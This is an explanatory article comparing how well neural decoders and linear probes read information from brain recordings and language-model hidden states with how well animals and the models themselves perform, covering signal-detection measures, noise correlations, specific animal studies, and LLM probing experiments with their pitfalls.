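# Why decodable information fails to drive behavior in brains and in neural networks

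## How decoders, probes and behavior are scored against each other

Neural decoding means recovering a fact about the world, such as the direction a pattern drifts across a screen, from recorded brain activity. A researcher fits a *decoder*, which is a classifier or estimator, to the recordings and counts how often it gets the fact right. People who study artificial neural networks do the same with a network's internal activations and call the fitted classifier, which is usually linear, a *probe*. In both fields, the classifier is often more accurate than the animal or language model that produced the activity. The *decoder-behavior gap* is how much more accurate the classifier is on the same items.

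Neuroscientists have three main explanations for the gap. Later stages of the brain may combine the neurons' signals badly. Noise shared between neurons may leave less information in the whole population than a small recording suggests. Or the recorded activity may carry information that plays no part in the task. The same explanations are possible for language models, which are easier to inspect because a researcher can record every number in the network and change any of them.

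*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probing, the method both fields share, to brain-imaging studies from 2003 and 2005 that decoded what people were looking at. Several groups applied it to artificial networks in 2016.

### What the researcher records

A typical animal experiment runs for hundreds of trials. *BrainWideBench* describes a simple visual task used by the International Brain Laboratory, a research consortium. A striped patch called a grating appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel to bring it to the center. A correct turn earns water. Meanwhile, electrodes record the spikes of many neurons at once. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) presented the consortium's recordings in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. The dataset spans 279 brain areas in 139 mice from 12 laboratories,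 according to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*. Each trial provides the stimulus (which determines the correct answer), a spike count for each neuron, and the animal's choice.

A linear decoder gives each neuron a weight, sums the weighted activity and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on one set of trials and test them on another, because a decoder with hundreds of weights can fit noise in its training trials. *Pyramidal cell types drive functionally distinct cortical activity patterns during decision-making*, a study of mouse cortex, takes the usual precautions: at least 250 trials per session, a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, and ten rounds of fitting, each tested on a different tenth of the trials. Its decoder predicted the mouse's choice, whether or not that choice was correct. Measuring the gap between decoder and behavior requires a decoder for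 the correct answer, whose accuracy can be compared with the mouse's on the same trials.

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token position and updates that vector at every layer. The vector at a given layer and position is called a *hidden state*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how each layer updates the vector by adding the outputs of an attention module and a small feed-forward network. The attention module brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward network works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the *unembedding* matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a *logit*. The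 model then outputs the token with the highest logit or picks one at random, favoring those with high scores.

For a yes-or-no question, two of those scores matter most. Their difference is the *logit margin*, and Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write it as a single weighted sum: the final hidden state times the difference between the YES row and the NO row of the unembedding matrix. If the model must choose between those two tokens, a positive margin gives YES and a negative one NO. So the last step of the model has exactly the form of a linear decoder, with weights that training has fixed and a threshold at zero. Nobody can write down the corresponding weights for a mouse. (A model that writes freely may also produce neither word, and the researcher then has to decide how to score the answer.)

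*LUMOS* (2026) trains its probes with a nearly standard procedure. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, records the hidden state at the last token in every layer, and fits a separate logistic regression per layer. It then picks the best layer on a development set and scores that layer's probe on test questions. This probe judges an answer that is already in the model's input. *Structured but Silent* (2026) instead takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compares the probe's prediction with the classification that the same model later states in words.

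How test items are chosen matters as much as how many there are. Villuri and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion follows from its premises, using 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics. A random split would have put every structure in both the training and test items, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing the structure. They therefore trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each structure had been held out once. They chose the layer using only the training structures.

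### Signal, noise and threshold

Any linear readout turns a state into one number. "Readout" here covers both the researcher's weighted sum and the operation by which the brain or the model turns its own state into a response. Over many trials, two classes of item, such as left and right gratings, produce two overlapping spreads of numbers. *D-prime* is the distance between their averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise around them. The *decision threshold* is the value that the number must exceed to produce one response rather than the other. If both spreads are bell curves of equal width, the classes are equally common and the threshold lies halfway between the averages, the proportion correct is Φ(d-prime/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d-prime of 1 gives 69% correct and a d-prime of 2 gives 84%.

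A mouse shows only its responses, so the experimenter has to calculate its d-prime from counts of them. The experimenter converts the hit rate (how often the animal reports a signal that is there) and the false-alarm rate (how often it reports one that is absent) to z-scores, then subtracts the second from the first. For an observer with no bias toward either response, d-prime equals 2Φ⁻¹(proportion correct), the formula in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*. The calculation fails for an observer who gives the same response on every trial. With a language model, the researcher can avoid this problem by examining the logit margins directly.

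A badly placed threshold can reduce accuracy to chance without changing the *AUC*, or area under the curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves across its whole range. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

For two equal bell curves the AUC is Φ(d-prime/√2), which is always higher than the accuracy at the same d-prime. Villuri and colleagues' probe on a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.964 and, on the same trials, an accuracy of 89.8%. Comparing that AUC with a model's behavioral accuracy would add more than six points to the apparent gap simply because the two measures differ. An AUC is comparable to behavioral accuracy only when the observer gets one example of each class and must pick out the positive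 one. Single-neuron studies work this way. *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* plots a monkey's proportion correct at each contrast beside the AUC that one neuron's spike counts gave for telling a stimulus inside its receptive field (the patch of the visual field that drives it) from one outside.

The next step is to say how good a readout could have been. Let *m* be the vector of mean differences, one entry per neuron or hidden-state coordinate, showing how far that unit's average moves between the two classes. Let *S* be the noise covariance matrix, which holds each unit's noise variance and the extent to which units fluctuate together. A readout with weights *w* then has

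d-prime = w·m / √(wᵀSw).

The top line is the signal that survives the weighting and the bottom line is the noise that survives it. The weights that maximize the ratio are S⁻¹m, and they give

best d-prime = √(mᵀS⁻¹m).

*Readout efficiency* is the square of the first quantity divided by the square of the second. The quantities are squared because squared d-primes add up when the sources of evidence are independent. An efficiency of 50% therefore means that the reader does as well as a perfect reader with half the independent evidence. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) rely on the same additivity in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, where they measure information as the square of d-prime per degree of difference between stimuli. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* similarly describes efficiency as the fraction of task-relevant information that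 an observer accesses.

Vision scientists have long computed this number for people, using pixels in place of neurons. Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, asked volunteers whether a faint blob was present at a marked spot in a noisy image. Average efficiency ranged from 35% to 59%, depending on the texture of the noise. Because efficiency here is measured against the information in the image, these figures include losses anywhere between the screen and the mouse click. In a language model, researchers can isolate the last step. Villuri and colleagues report a d-prime of 1.72 along the smallest model's own readout direction and 2.28 along the probe's. Squaring the ratio gives an efficiency of about 57%, which is probably a slight overestimate because a fitted probe can at most match the best attainable d-prime.

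### An example with two units

Suppose a decoder reads two units. When the stimulus changes, the first unit's average response rises by 1 and the second's stays the same, so m = (1, 0). Both units have a noise variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. A *noise correlation* is trial-to-trial variation that neurons share while the stimulus stays the same. *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* lists shifts in arousal and attention as possible sources.

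| Readout | Weights | Signal | Noise (s.d.) | d-prime | Correct | AUC | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear decoder | (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 80% | 0.88 | 100% |
| First unit alone | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69% | 0.76 | 36% |
| Equal weights | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.90 | 0.53 | 60% | 0.65 | 10% |

On its own, the second unit carries no information about the stimulus, yet the best decoder gives it a large negative weight. When the second unit is above its average, the first unit's noise is probably high too, by 0.8 of the excess on average. Subtracting that amount cuts the noise variance from 1 to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and leaves the signal unchanged, since the second unit's average is the same for both stimuli. With equal weights, the shared noise adds up instead, raising the variance to 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.6, and the sum does worse than the first unit alone.

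If an animal's brain reads the first unit and ignores the second, the animal gets 69% right. The experimenter's decoder gets 80% from the same two units because it uses the second to subtract noise from the first. This method fails against *information-limiting noise*, which looks just like a change in the stimulus, because subtracting the noise would also subtract the signal.

A unit that carries no signal can still improve decoding by cancelling noise in another unit. Statisticians call such a unit a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case, in which the second unit consists of exactly the noise that contaminates the first, so weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal perfectly. That paper and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and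 colleagues, 2026) both raise the concern that people read large weights as a sign of importance. Likewise, a probe's weights don't necessarily show where a network stores an answer.

Real neurons behave somewhat like this. About a third of the mouse visual neurons that Kafashan and colleagues recorded had no appreciable tuning to the stimulus, but the team kept them in the analysis because they might contribute through noise correlations. *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons* reports that cells in the human hippocampus and amygdala, including cells that did not signal the category of a remembered picture, fluctuated together with neighbors that did.

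*Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* (Adibi, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of weights matters in practice. They vibrated the whiskers of anesthetized rats at different strengths and compared the best linear weights with a plain sum of spike counts. For groups of eight neurons, the best weights improved discrimination by 96.8%, measured as the AUC's distance above 0.5. With one set of weights for all pairs of strengths, as a real downstream neuron would probably have to use, the gain averaged 54.8% across groups of all sizes. Because the rats were unconscious and made no choices, these results show how much a good readout could gain over a crude one, but not which of the two a rat's brain resembles.

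### Why some gap is expected

If a response depends on the right answer only through some internal state, the response cannot carry more information about that answer than the state does. This theorem is called the *data-processing inequality*. In the language model, the final hidden state determines the logit margin, which determines the emitted word. The first step reduces a long vector to one number, and the second keeps only that number's sign, so it would be surprising if no information were lost. A probe beating the model is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of anything unusual. It is more informative to measure how much information is lost and at which step.

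The theorem alone also permits absurd comparisons. Everything an animal sees passes through its retina, so a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal activity. Ivanova and colleagues note that neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina", and nobody takes it to mean that the retina recognizes objects. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, the prompt already determines the right answer, so an unrestricted probe could in principle work out the proof itself. Researchers keep decoders linear partly for this reason, and partly because a weighted sum roughly approximates what the next stage could do with the signal. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that the branches of real neurons compute nonlinearly, as do most steps from one network layer to the next. At the unembedding, however, the model itself uses a linear readout.

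The information about a prompt that a linear probe can read may increase from layer to layer, even though the total information about the prompt cannot. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the AUC for logical validity stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. The layers in between converted information already in the prompt into a form that a weighted sum can use.

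Behavior can also be more accurate than a decoder. The inequality compares a response with the *whole* state behind it, which researchers can rarely record. Kafashan and colleagues recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice, an area with at least 283,000. From those cells they estimated that two drift directions would have to differ by about 15.2 degrees for a decoder to tell them apart 80% of the time. Other laboratories' estimates of mice's behavioral thresholds range from 6.6 degrees to 30 or 40. The stimuli differed between studies and the recorded mice were only watching, so these figures don't establish that mice outperform the decoder. They do show that a sample of about one neuron in a thousand provides little information about an upper limit. Older electrode studies recorded far fewer cells, and *A neural basis for the spatial suppression of visual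 motion perception* used only two to eight on any given day.

The animal may also use information outside the recorded signal. In the International Brain Laboratory's task, the grating appears on one side with probability 0.8 and on the other with probability 0.2, and these odds switch after a stretch of trials. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* found that mice estimate the odds and use them to choose more accurately. A decoder limited to activity evoked by the grating would not have access to these odds.

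Every activation in a language model can be recorded, but a probe normally gets one layer at one position. The answer depends on more than a hidden state halfway up the network, because later attention modules can still bring in information from other positions. Only the final hidden state at the answer position contains everything that determines the next token, and even that state changes if the model writes out its reasoning first. When Villuri and colleagues let the smallest model reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering, it got 90.2% right, about the same as the 89.8% that the probe had reached on hidden states from runs where the model answered immediately. A probe score from before the reasoning and a behavioral score from after it measure different computations.

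Too little training data also weakens a decoder. The best weights depend on S, and a thousand units have nearly half a million pairwise correlations. Kafashan and colleagues estimate that a decoder needs roughly as many repeats of each stimulus as there are neurons. Adibi and colleagues easily met that requirement with eight neurons, and their weights, fitted on 50 trials per stimulus, kept 95.7% of their discriminability on the other 50. A probe on the small language model has only 1,200 labeled trials for a hidden state of about a thousand numbers, so researchers penalize large weights to avoid fitting noise. If such a probe finds little, it may have had too few examples, and its score is a lower bound on what a linear readout of that state could achieve.

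## How far decoders outperform animals and language models

One of the largest reported gaps comes from mouse vision. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once while mice looked at gratings tilted at random angles. The smallest difference in tilt a decoder could detect from these recordings was 0.35 degrees in the primary visual cortex and 0.37 degrees in higher visual areas, almost 100 times smaller than the behavioral thresholds other researchers had reported for mice.

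No single neuron comes close to this precision, because its response to the same grating varies widely from one showing to the next. The team used linear regression to weight each neuron's response, and the weighted sums varied far less than the individual responses. With about 20,000 neurons, the sums distinguished a 45-degree grating from a 46-degree one on 95% of test trials. Mice in another laboratory could tell gratings apart only when their angles differed by at least 29 degrees.

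If d-prime grows in proportion to the angle between two gratings, a hundredfold difference in threshold means a hundredfold difference in d-prime. Squaring that ratio puts the mouse's readout efficiency at about one in 10,000. This isn't directly comparable to the 57% for Villuri and colleagues' smallest model, which covered only the model's last step, while the mouse's figure covers everything between the visual cortex and the response.

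Stringer and colleagues found that neither the properties of the stimuli nor the animals' arousal could explain the discrepancy. When they recorded from mice performing a discrimination task, variability in the primary visual cortex did not explain variability in behavior, and activity related to behavior arose in a network of non-sensory areas instead. They concluded that downstream decoders, meaning later stages of the mouse's brain, limit what mice can discriminate. Kong, Wang and Xiao (2023), in *Neuron populations across layer 2-6 in the mouse visual cortex*, summarize the result the same way. But the argument is largely by elimination and does not identify which stage loses the information. Stringer and colleagues also suggest that mice may use the fine detail for some other computation but be unable to report it.

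The hundredfold figure also depends on which mice the decoder is compared with. *First spikes in visual cortex enable perceptual discrimination* reports on three mice that learned to distinguish gratings 45 degrees apart and were then retrained on a difference of 15 degrees. They reached about 90% correct, so 29 degrees is not a fixed limit. Against the lowest published threshold, 6.6 degrees, the decoder's advantage falls from about 80-fold to about 19-fold, which is still large.

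The neural threshold also depends on the recording. Kafashan and colleagues estimated a threshold of about 15 degrees from only a few hundred neurons, although this was for drift direction, not tilt. According to Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the study with Carsen Stringer, suspects that other groups found a closer match with behavior because they recorded fewer neurons. Pachitariu thinks researchers can measure finer differences by recording more neurons and showing more stimuli. How fine a difference they can measure depends on how much noise the neurons share.

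### Cases where a few neurons match the animal

Thirty years earlier, researchers had been surprised by how well animals used the information in their neurons. In *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989) recorded single neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a motion-responsive part of the monkey's visual cortex. Most neurons were at least as sensitive and reliable as the monkey.

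Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, extended the work to 216 neurons in three monkeys. A monkey watched flickering dots for two seconds and then reported which of two opposite directions they had moved in. Only some of the dots moved together, while the rest appeared at random, and the researchers made the task harder by reducing the proportion that moved together. Before each experiment, they matched the display's size, speed and direction to the preferences of the neuron under study. They then compared neuron and monkey on the same trials. For most neurons, the neuron and the monkey had very similar thresholds, and their performance improved in very similar ways as the motion became stronger.

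Earlier studies had found most neurons much less sensitive than the animal. Britten and colleagues note that most of those studies combined neural and behavioral data from different times and conditions, and often from different species. How well the stimulus suits the neuron probably matters too. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* describes a different task, in which monkeys reported whether a moving pattern looked coherent or transparent. The typical MT neuron was significantly less sensitive than the monkey, and only the most sensitive neurons matched or beat it.

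It is puzzling when a monkey does no better than one of its neurons, because it has many to draw on. If their noise were independent, 100 equally good neurons would together have ten times the d-prime of one. Britten and colleagues suggested two explanations. The monkey may rely on only a few neurons, or it may pool many whose noise is partly shared, so that averaging removes little of it. A decoder with access to the other neurons could easily beat the monkey if the monkey relies on only a few, but it would gain much less if the noise is shared.

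Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, trained mice to lick one of two ports depending on which way a briefly shown grating tilted. Showing the grating for longer improved accuracy only up to somewhat less than 100 milliseconds. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex, accuracy dropped, which suggests that the task depends on this area.

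The team then recorded from the area while showing similar gratings. With short, faint stimuli, the average neuron fired no spikes on the vast majority of trials. Only about 11% of the recorded units consistently discriminated the two tilts, and those were right just a few percentage points more often than chance. A linear decoder would need an estimated 50 to 100 such units to match the mice, which is less than 0.1% of the neurons available.

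That estimate gives only the number of neurons at which the gap is zero, not how well a decoder with 10,000 neurons would perform. *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats* gives an idea of how quickly the score can climb. Its decoders were close to 100% correct with 100 or more neurons from the rat's visual cortex, so the researchers used only 20 to see any effect of their stimuli. But they assembled these populations from neurons recorded at different times, which removes any noise that the neurons would have shared. The near-perfect scores may therefore overstate what 100 neurons in a living rat can convey at once.

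### Vowels in the ferret's auditory cortex

The gap also appears in hearing. In *Sound identity is represented robustly in auditory cortex during perceptual constancy*, Town, Wood and Bizley (2018) trained four ferrets to go left or right depending on which of two vowels they heard. The researchers then varied the pitch, loudness and location of the sounds, none of which affected the correct answer. The ferrets performed well, and usually needed no more than about ten presentations to adjust to a new version.

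Meanwhile, electrodes in the ferrets' auditory cortex recorded 502 units that responded to sound (a unit is one neuron or a small cluster that the electrode cannot separate). Between 36% and 41% of the units carried information about the vowel despite the changes in pitch, loudness or location. A decoder that combined units identified vowels more accurately than the ferrets did. The recordings come from ferrets performing the task they were scored on, so the gap does not come just from comparing different animals in different laboratories.

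Only two ferrets could tell whispered vowels apart, yet 29% of the units still carried information about which vowel it was. In units that carried information only about the vowel, that information arrived later for whispered vowels than for vowels that differed in pitch or location. Town and colleagues found that behavior was related to when the information arrived rather than how much there was. A late signal may be of little use to the stage that processes it, although the data show only that delay and failure occurred together.

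### Facts that a language model ranks first but never writes

The most careful measurement of this gap in language models concerns factual knowledge. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) first defines what it means for a model to know a fact, because a single answer is a poor test. A model may give a wrong answer while scoring the right one almost as highly, or classify "NYC" as correct but not "New York City".

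Their measure, *K*, requires a list of correct and incorrect answers to a question and some way of scoring each one. *K* is the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. It is close to an AUC computed separately for each question. A second measure, *K\**, equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

*External* scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while *internal* scores can use its hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and "P(True)", the probability that the model labels a proposed answer correct when asked. Their internal score was the output of a linear probe. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external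 score, by a statistically significant margin.

The bus called the Volvo B58 makes a good example, because BMW makes an engine with the same code. These are the scores that the model Gemma 2 9B gave to six answers when asked which company produces the Volvo B58:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
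| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and only the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. However, the probe scores every answer below 0.5, so a researcher who used it to accept or reject answers at that usual threshold would have rejected all six. *K* doesn't reflect this because, like an AUC, it depends only on how the answers are ranked.

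The full experiment used about 1,700 test questions on four topics: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it had not come up. A second language model graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of the grades by hand. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, which shared no relevant people, products or works with the test questions.

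The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every topic. Its *K* was higher than the best external score's by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, an average of 40% (a rise in *K* from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%). In a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the gap was 12.5%. Llama has a quarter as many parameters as Qwen but nearly the same gap, so size alone does not explain the differences between models.

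For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. One such answer was "Volvo Buses"; the model produced "Volvo" but never the full name. The model gives these answers so little probability that further sampling would rarely help, so bad luck alone doesn't explain the failure.

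The probe might have succeeded by recognizing the style of reference answers rather than by drawing on the model's knowledge. In training, its correct examples always matched the reference answer's wording, while its incorrect examples were unusual answers sampled from the model. A preference for the reference style would also have raised its scores for the correct answers that the researchers added by hand. Gekhman and colleagues tested for such cues by training classifiers on the words alone and on the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before any processing. On new questions, both classifiers scored within about a percentage point of 50%, while the probe scored 64%. A simple textual cue is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's success, although the probe is still often wrong.

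The gap's size is less certain than its existence. Gekhman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, because a better internal score might reveal more knowledge. But their definition requires the internal score to beat *every* external one, and they tried only three, so a better way of asking the model to check its answers could narrow the gap.

### Counting from the final hidden state

Gekhman and colleagues took the probe's input from whichever layer worked best, so later layers could have lost some of the information. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) avoided this problem by training linear probes on the final hidden state, which is the input to the model's last step.

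Two models that take video frames and text as input, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, had to count repeated actions in videos, such as gym exercises. Each clip contained 1 to 20 complete repetitions, and all counts were equally common in the main comparison. The probe was trained on 1,000 labeled clips and tested on clips from different source videos.

| Model and number of repetitions | Average error of the model's answer | Average error of the probe |
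|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, all clips | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 14–20 | 6.35 | 2.75 |
| Qwen3-VL, all clips | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-VL, 14–20 | 13.43 | 3.54 |

The models' answers clustered on a few numbers, almost regardless of what was in the video. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the models' scores for the words "one" to "twenty", the most common choice was "fifteen" for Qwen3-VL and "eighteen" for Cosmos-Reason2.

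Part of this gap arises because the probe was trained on labels from 1 to 20, while the models received no hint of the range. Answering "10" every time, without looking at the video, would give an average error of 5.0, lower than Qwen3-VL's 7.88. Correlations are a better guide because knowing the range alone doesn't raise them. After Khoshnoodi and Bargal adjusted for clip length, the correlation with the true count was 0.71 for Cosmos-Reason2's probe and 0.33 for the model's own answers.

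The results from earlier layers also call for caution. A probe after the first block of Cosmos-Reason2 had an average error of 2.91, a full repetition lower than that of the model's final answer. One block does very little processing, so the probe may have picked up something cruder than a count of push-ups, such as the length of the clip, since this model receives more frames from longer videos. Length can't be the whole explanation, because a predictor that used only length had nearly twice the relative error of the final-layer probe.

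Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore made 10,000 artificial four-second clips in which a simple shape flashed, moved or changed color up to 20 times. The probes came within one of the true count on more than 90% of these clips, compared with 16% to 18% for the models' answers. But the models saw only 16 frames of each clip. Nobody can count 20 repetitions by watching 16 frames, so at high counts the probes had probably learned which pattern of frames went with which label. Clips with one to six repetitions avoid this problem because they have at least two frames per repetition. On those clips, the probes were within one 92% to 94% of the time and the models 54% to 58%. This is good evidence of a loss at the last step, though a smaller one than the overall figures suggest.

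### What makes a comparison fair

The gap between a decoder and an animal or model is most informative when both are tested on the same items. Britten and colleagues scored neuron and monkey on the same trials, and Khoshnoodi and Bargal took both readouts from the same run of the model. Stringer and colleagues' hundredfold figure, however, compares neurons in one set of mice with behavior in another. Sriram and colleagues matched the stimuli more closely, but their mice saw a round patch of grating during the task and a full screen of it during recording.

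The decoder and the animal should also have the same amount of time and the same timing precision. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026) point out in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* that neurons can carry information in spike times more precise than later stages can use. A decoder that records spikes to the nearest millisecond would then have information that the animal could not use. Sriram and colleagues' mice gained nothing from seeing a grating for longer than about 100 milliseconds, so a decoder that counted spikes for a whole second might use evidence that the mice ignore. In the ferret study, the researchers searched for the time window that worked best for each unit, which may not be the window the ferret's brain uses.

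Differences in training can favor either the decoder or the animal or model it is compared with. Sriram and colleagues' mice each completed thousands of trials, while the language models in these experiments answered without any training on the task and their probes learned from 1,000 or 2,000 labeled examples. When ferrets heard whispered vowels, the researchers rewarded them whichever way they went, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes, but the decoder was trained with the correct label for every whispered example. If an animal or model improved quickly when given the same feedback as the decoder, its earlier errors would have come more from a lack of training than from a failure to read out the information.

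The form of the response can change the result as much as any of these factors. Scoring a proposed answer, as a probe does, is easier than generating one. P(True) also has the model score a proposed answer, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment it beat the other two external scores every time. Comparing the probe only with the probability of generating an answer would have made Llama's gap look considerably larger.

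Gekhman and colleagues also used a probe to choose each model's answer to a question from 1,000 that the model had sampled. The chosen answer was correct on 23.7% of questions on average, compared with 21.2% when the model took the most likely token at each step. Choosing a correct answer whenever the sample contained one would have raised the score to 44.3%.

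## What the decoder adds that the brain or model does not have

A decoder's accuracy depends partly on what the recorded activity contains and partly on what the decoder learned from its training labels. The animal or language model usually doesn't see those labels. If much of the accuracy comes from them, the gap between decoder and behavior partly reflects what the researcher knows. Researchers can control for most of the ways this can happen, and when they do, several striking results shrink or vanish.

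### Labels that define the task

*Structured but Silent* shows how much labels can contribute. Its models sort user requests by what an assistant must do: look up outside information, process information, or change something in the world. Some of the sorting rules are arbitrary. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user means to book one, because only the literal verb matters.

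The probes learned these conventions from 1,600 labeled requests, while the models received definitions and four examples. On 920 test requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the model's own answers. A simple classifier trained on the same 1,600 labels, but using only the text of the requests, got 86.0%. Labels and text alone therefore account for 18 of the 26 points between the probes and the model, and only the other eight are evidence of anything specific to Llama's hidden states.

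The gap was 1.2 points for whether a request changes the world, where the prompt includes an explicit rule about verbs. It was 18.5 points for whether a request needs outside information, probably because it is harder to explain in a prompt what information a model should already have.

Labeled examples can specify a question that is hard to put into words, and they let the probe set its threshold correctly. Probes also take little compute and are useful when a model's own report may be untrustworthy. These are good reasons to use a probe, but they don't show that the model had the answer and failed to output it.

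A mouse starts with even less information about its task than a prompted model, because it has to learn from water rewards that the tilt of a grating matters. The decoder gets the exact tilt on each of thousands of trials. Linear regression compares each prediction with the true tilt and adjusts each neuron's weight to reduce the error. From a reward, the mouse can learn only whether its choice was right, not how far off its estimate was or which neurons were responsible. Long training may make up for this, so poor feedback is a weaker explanation when the gap between decoding and behavior persists in highly trained animals.

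### Choosing where to look

Suppose a network has 40 layers, none of which contains information about the answer, and a researcher tests a probe at each layer on 100 yes-or-no questions. A typical probe will get about 50 right, give or take 5. If the probes' errors are independent, the best of the 40 will get about 61 right. Neighboring layers have similar hidden states, so picking the best layer inflates the score less than this in practice. Picking the best time window in a brain recording inflates scores in the same way.

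Choosing the layer on separate data removes this excess. In Villuri and colleagues' study, doing so changed the AUC by no more than 0.001, because the signal was so strong that the choice of layer hardly mattered.

Even when the choice of layer is properly tested, a probe has an advantage over the model because it can read each label from a different layer. In *Structured but Silent*, the best probes for Llama's three labels used layers 14, 7 and 16 of 32. The model has to carry all of that information to its last layer before it can answer.

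### Random labels

A probe with enough capacity can learn almost any labeling of its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For their *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing which tag goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

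| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network beat the linear probe by a tenth of a point on part-of-speech tagging and by more than 21 points on the random task, so its small advantage in tagging may come from memorizing words. Shrinking the network helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

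Selectivity also depends on the layer. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer. If so, the control score reflects the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports this with its finding that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too simple, because a lookup table with no learned weights can solve it for every word in the training set.

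The survey by Barez and colleagues still presents selectivity as a standard check, but selectivity detects only memorization. A probe that itself learned a rule from its labels, such as how to add, would fail on random labels and so score as highly selective.

### Whether a probe for sums does the addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, had to rule this out. They gave the model Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and trained probes to identify the first digit of the correct answer from the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model answers. They chose 800 sums so that the model got about half of them wrong. In the deepest layers, the best probes were right more than 90% of the time. Even if all their errors fell on sums that the model also got wrong, they must have identified the right digit for about 80% of those.

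The hidden state may have contained either the correct digit or the two original numbers, which the probe learned to add. Using a linear probe does not rule out the second possibility, because addition is a weighted sum. If the size of each number lay along its own direction in the hidden state, a linear probe could add the numbers by weighting both directions equally.

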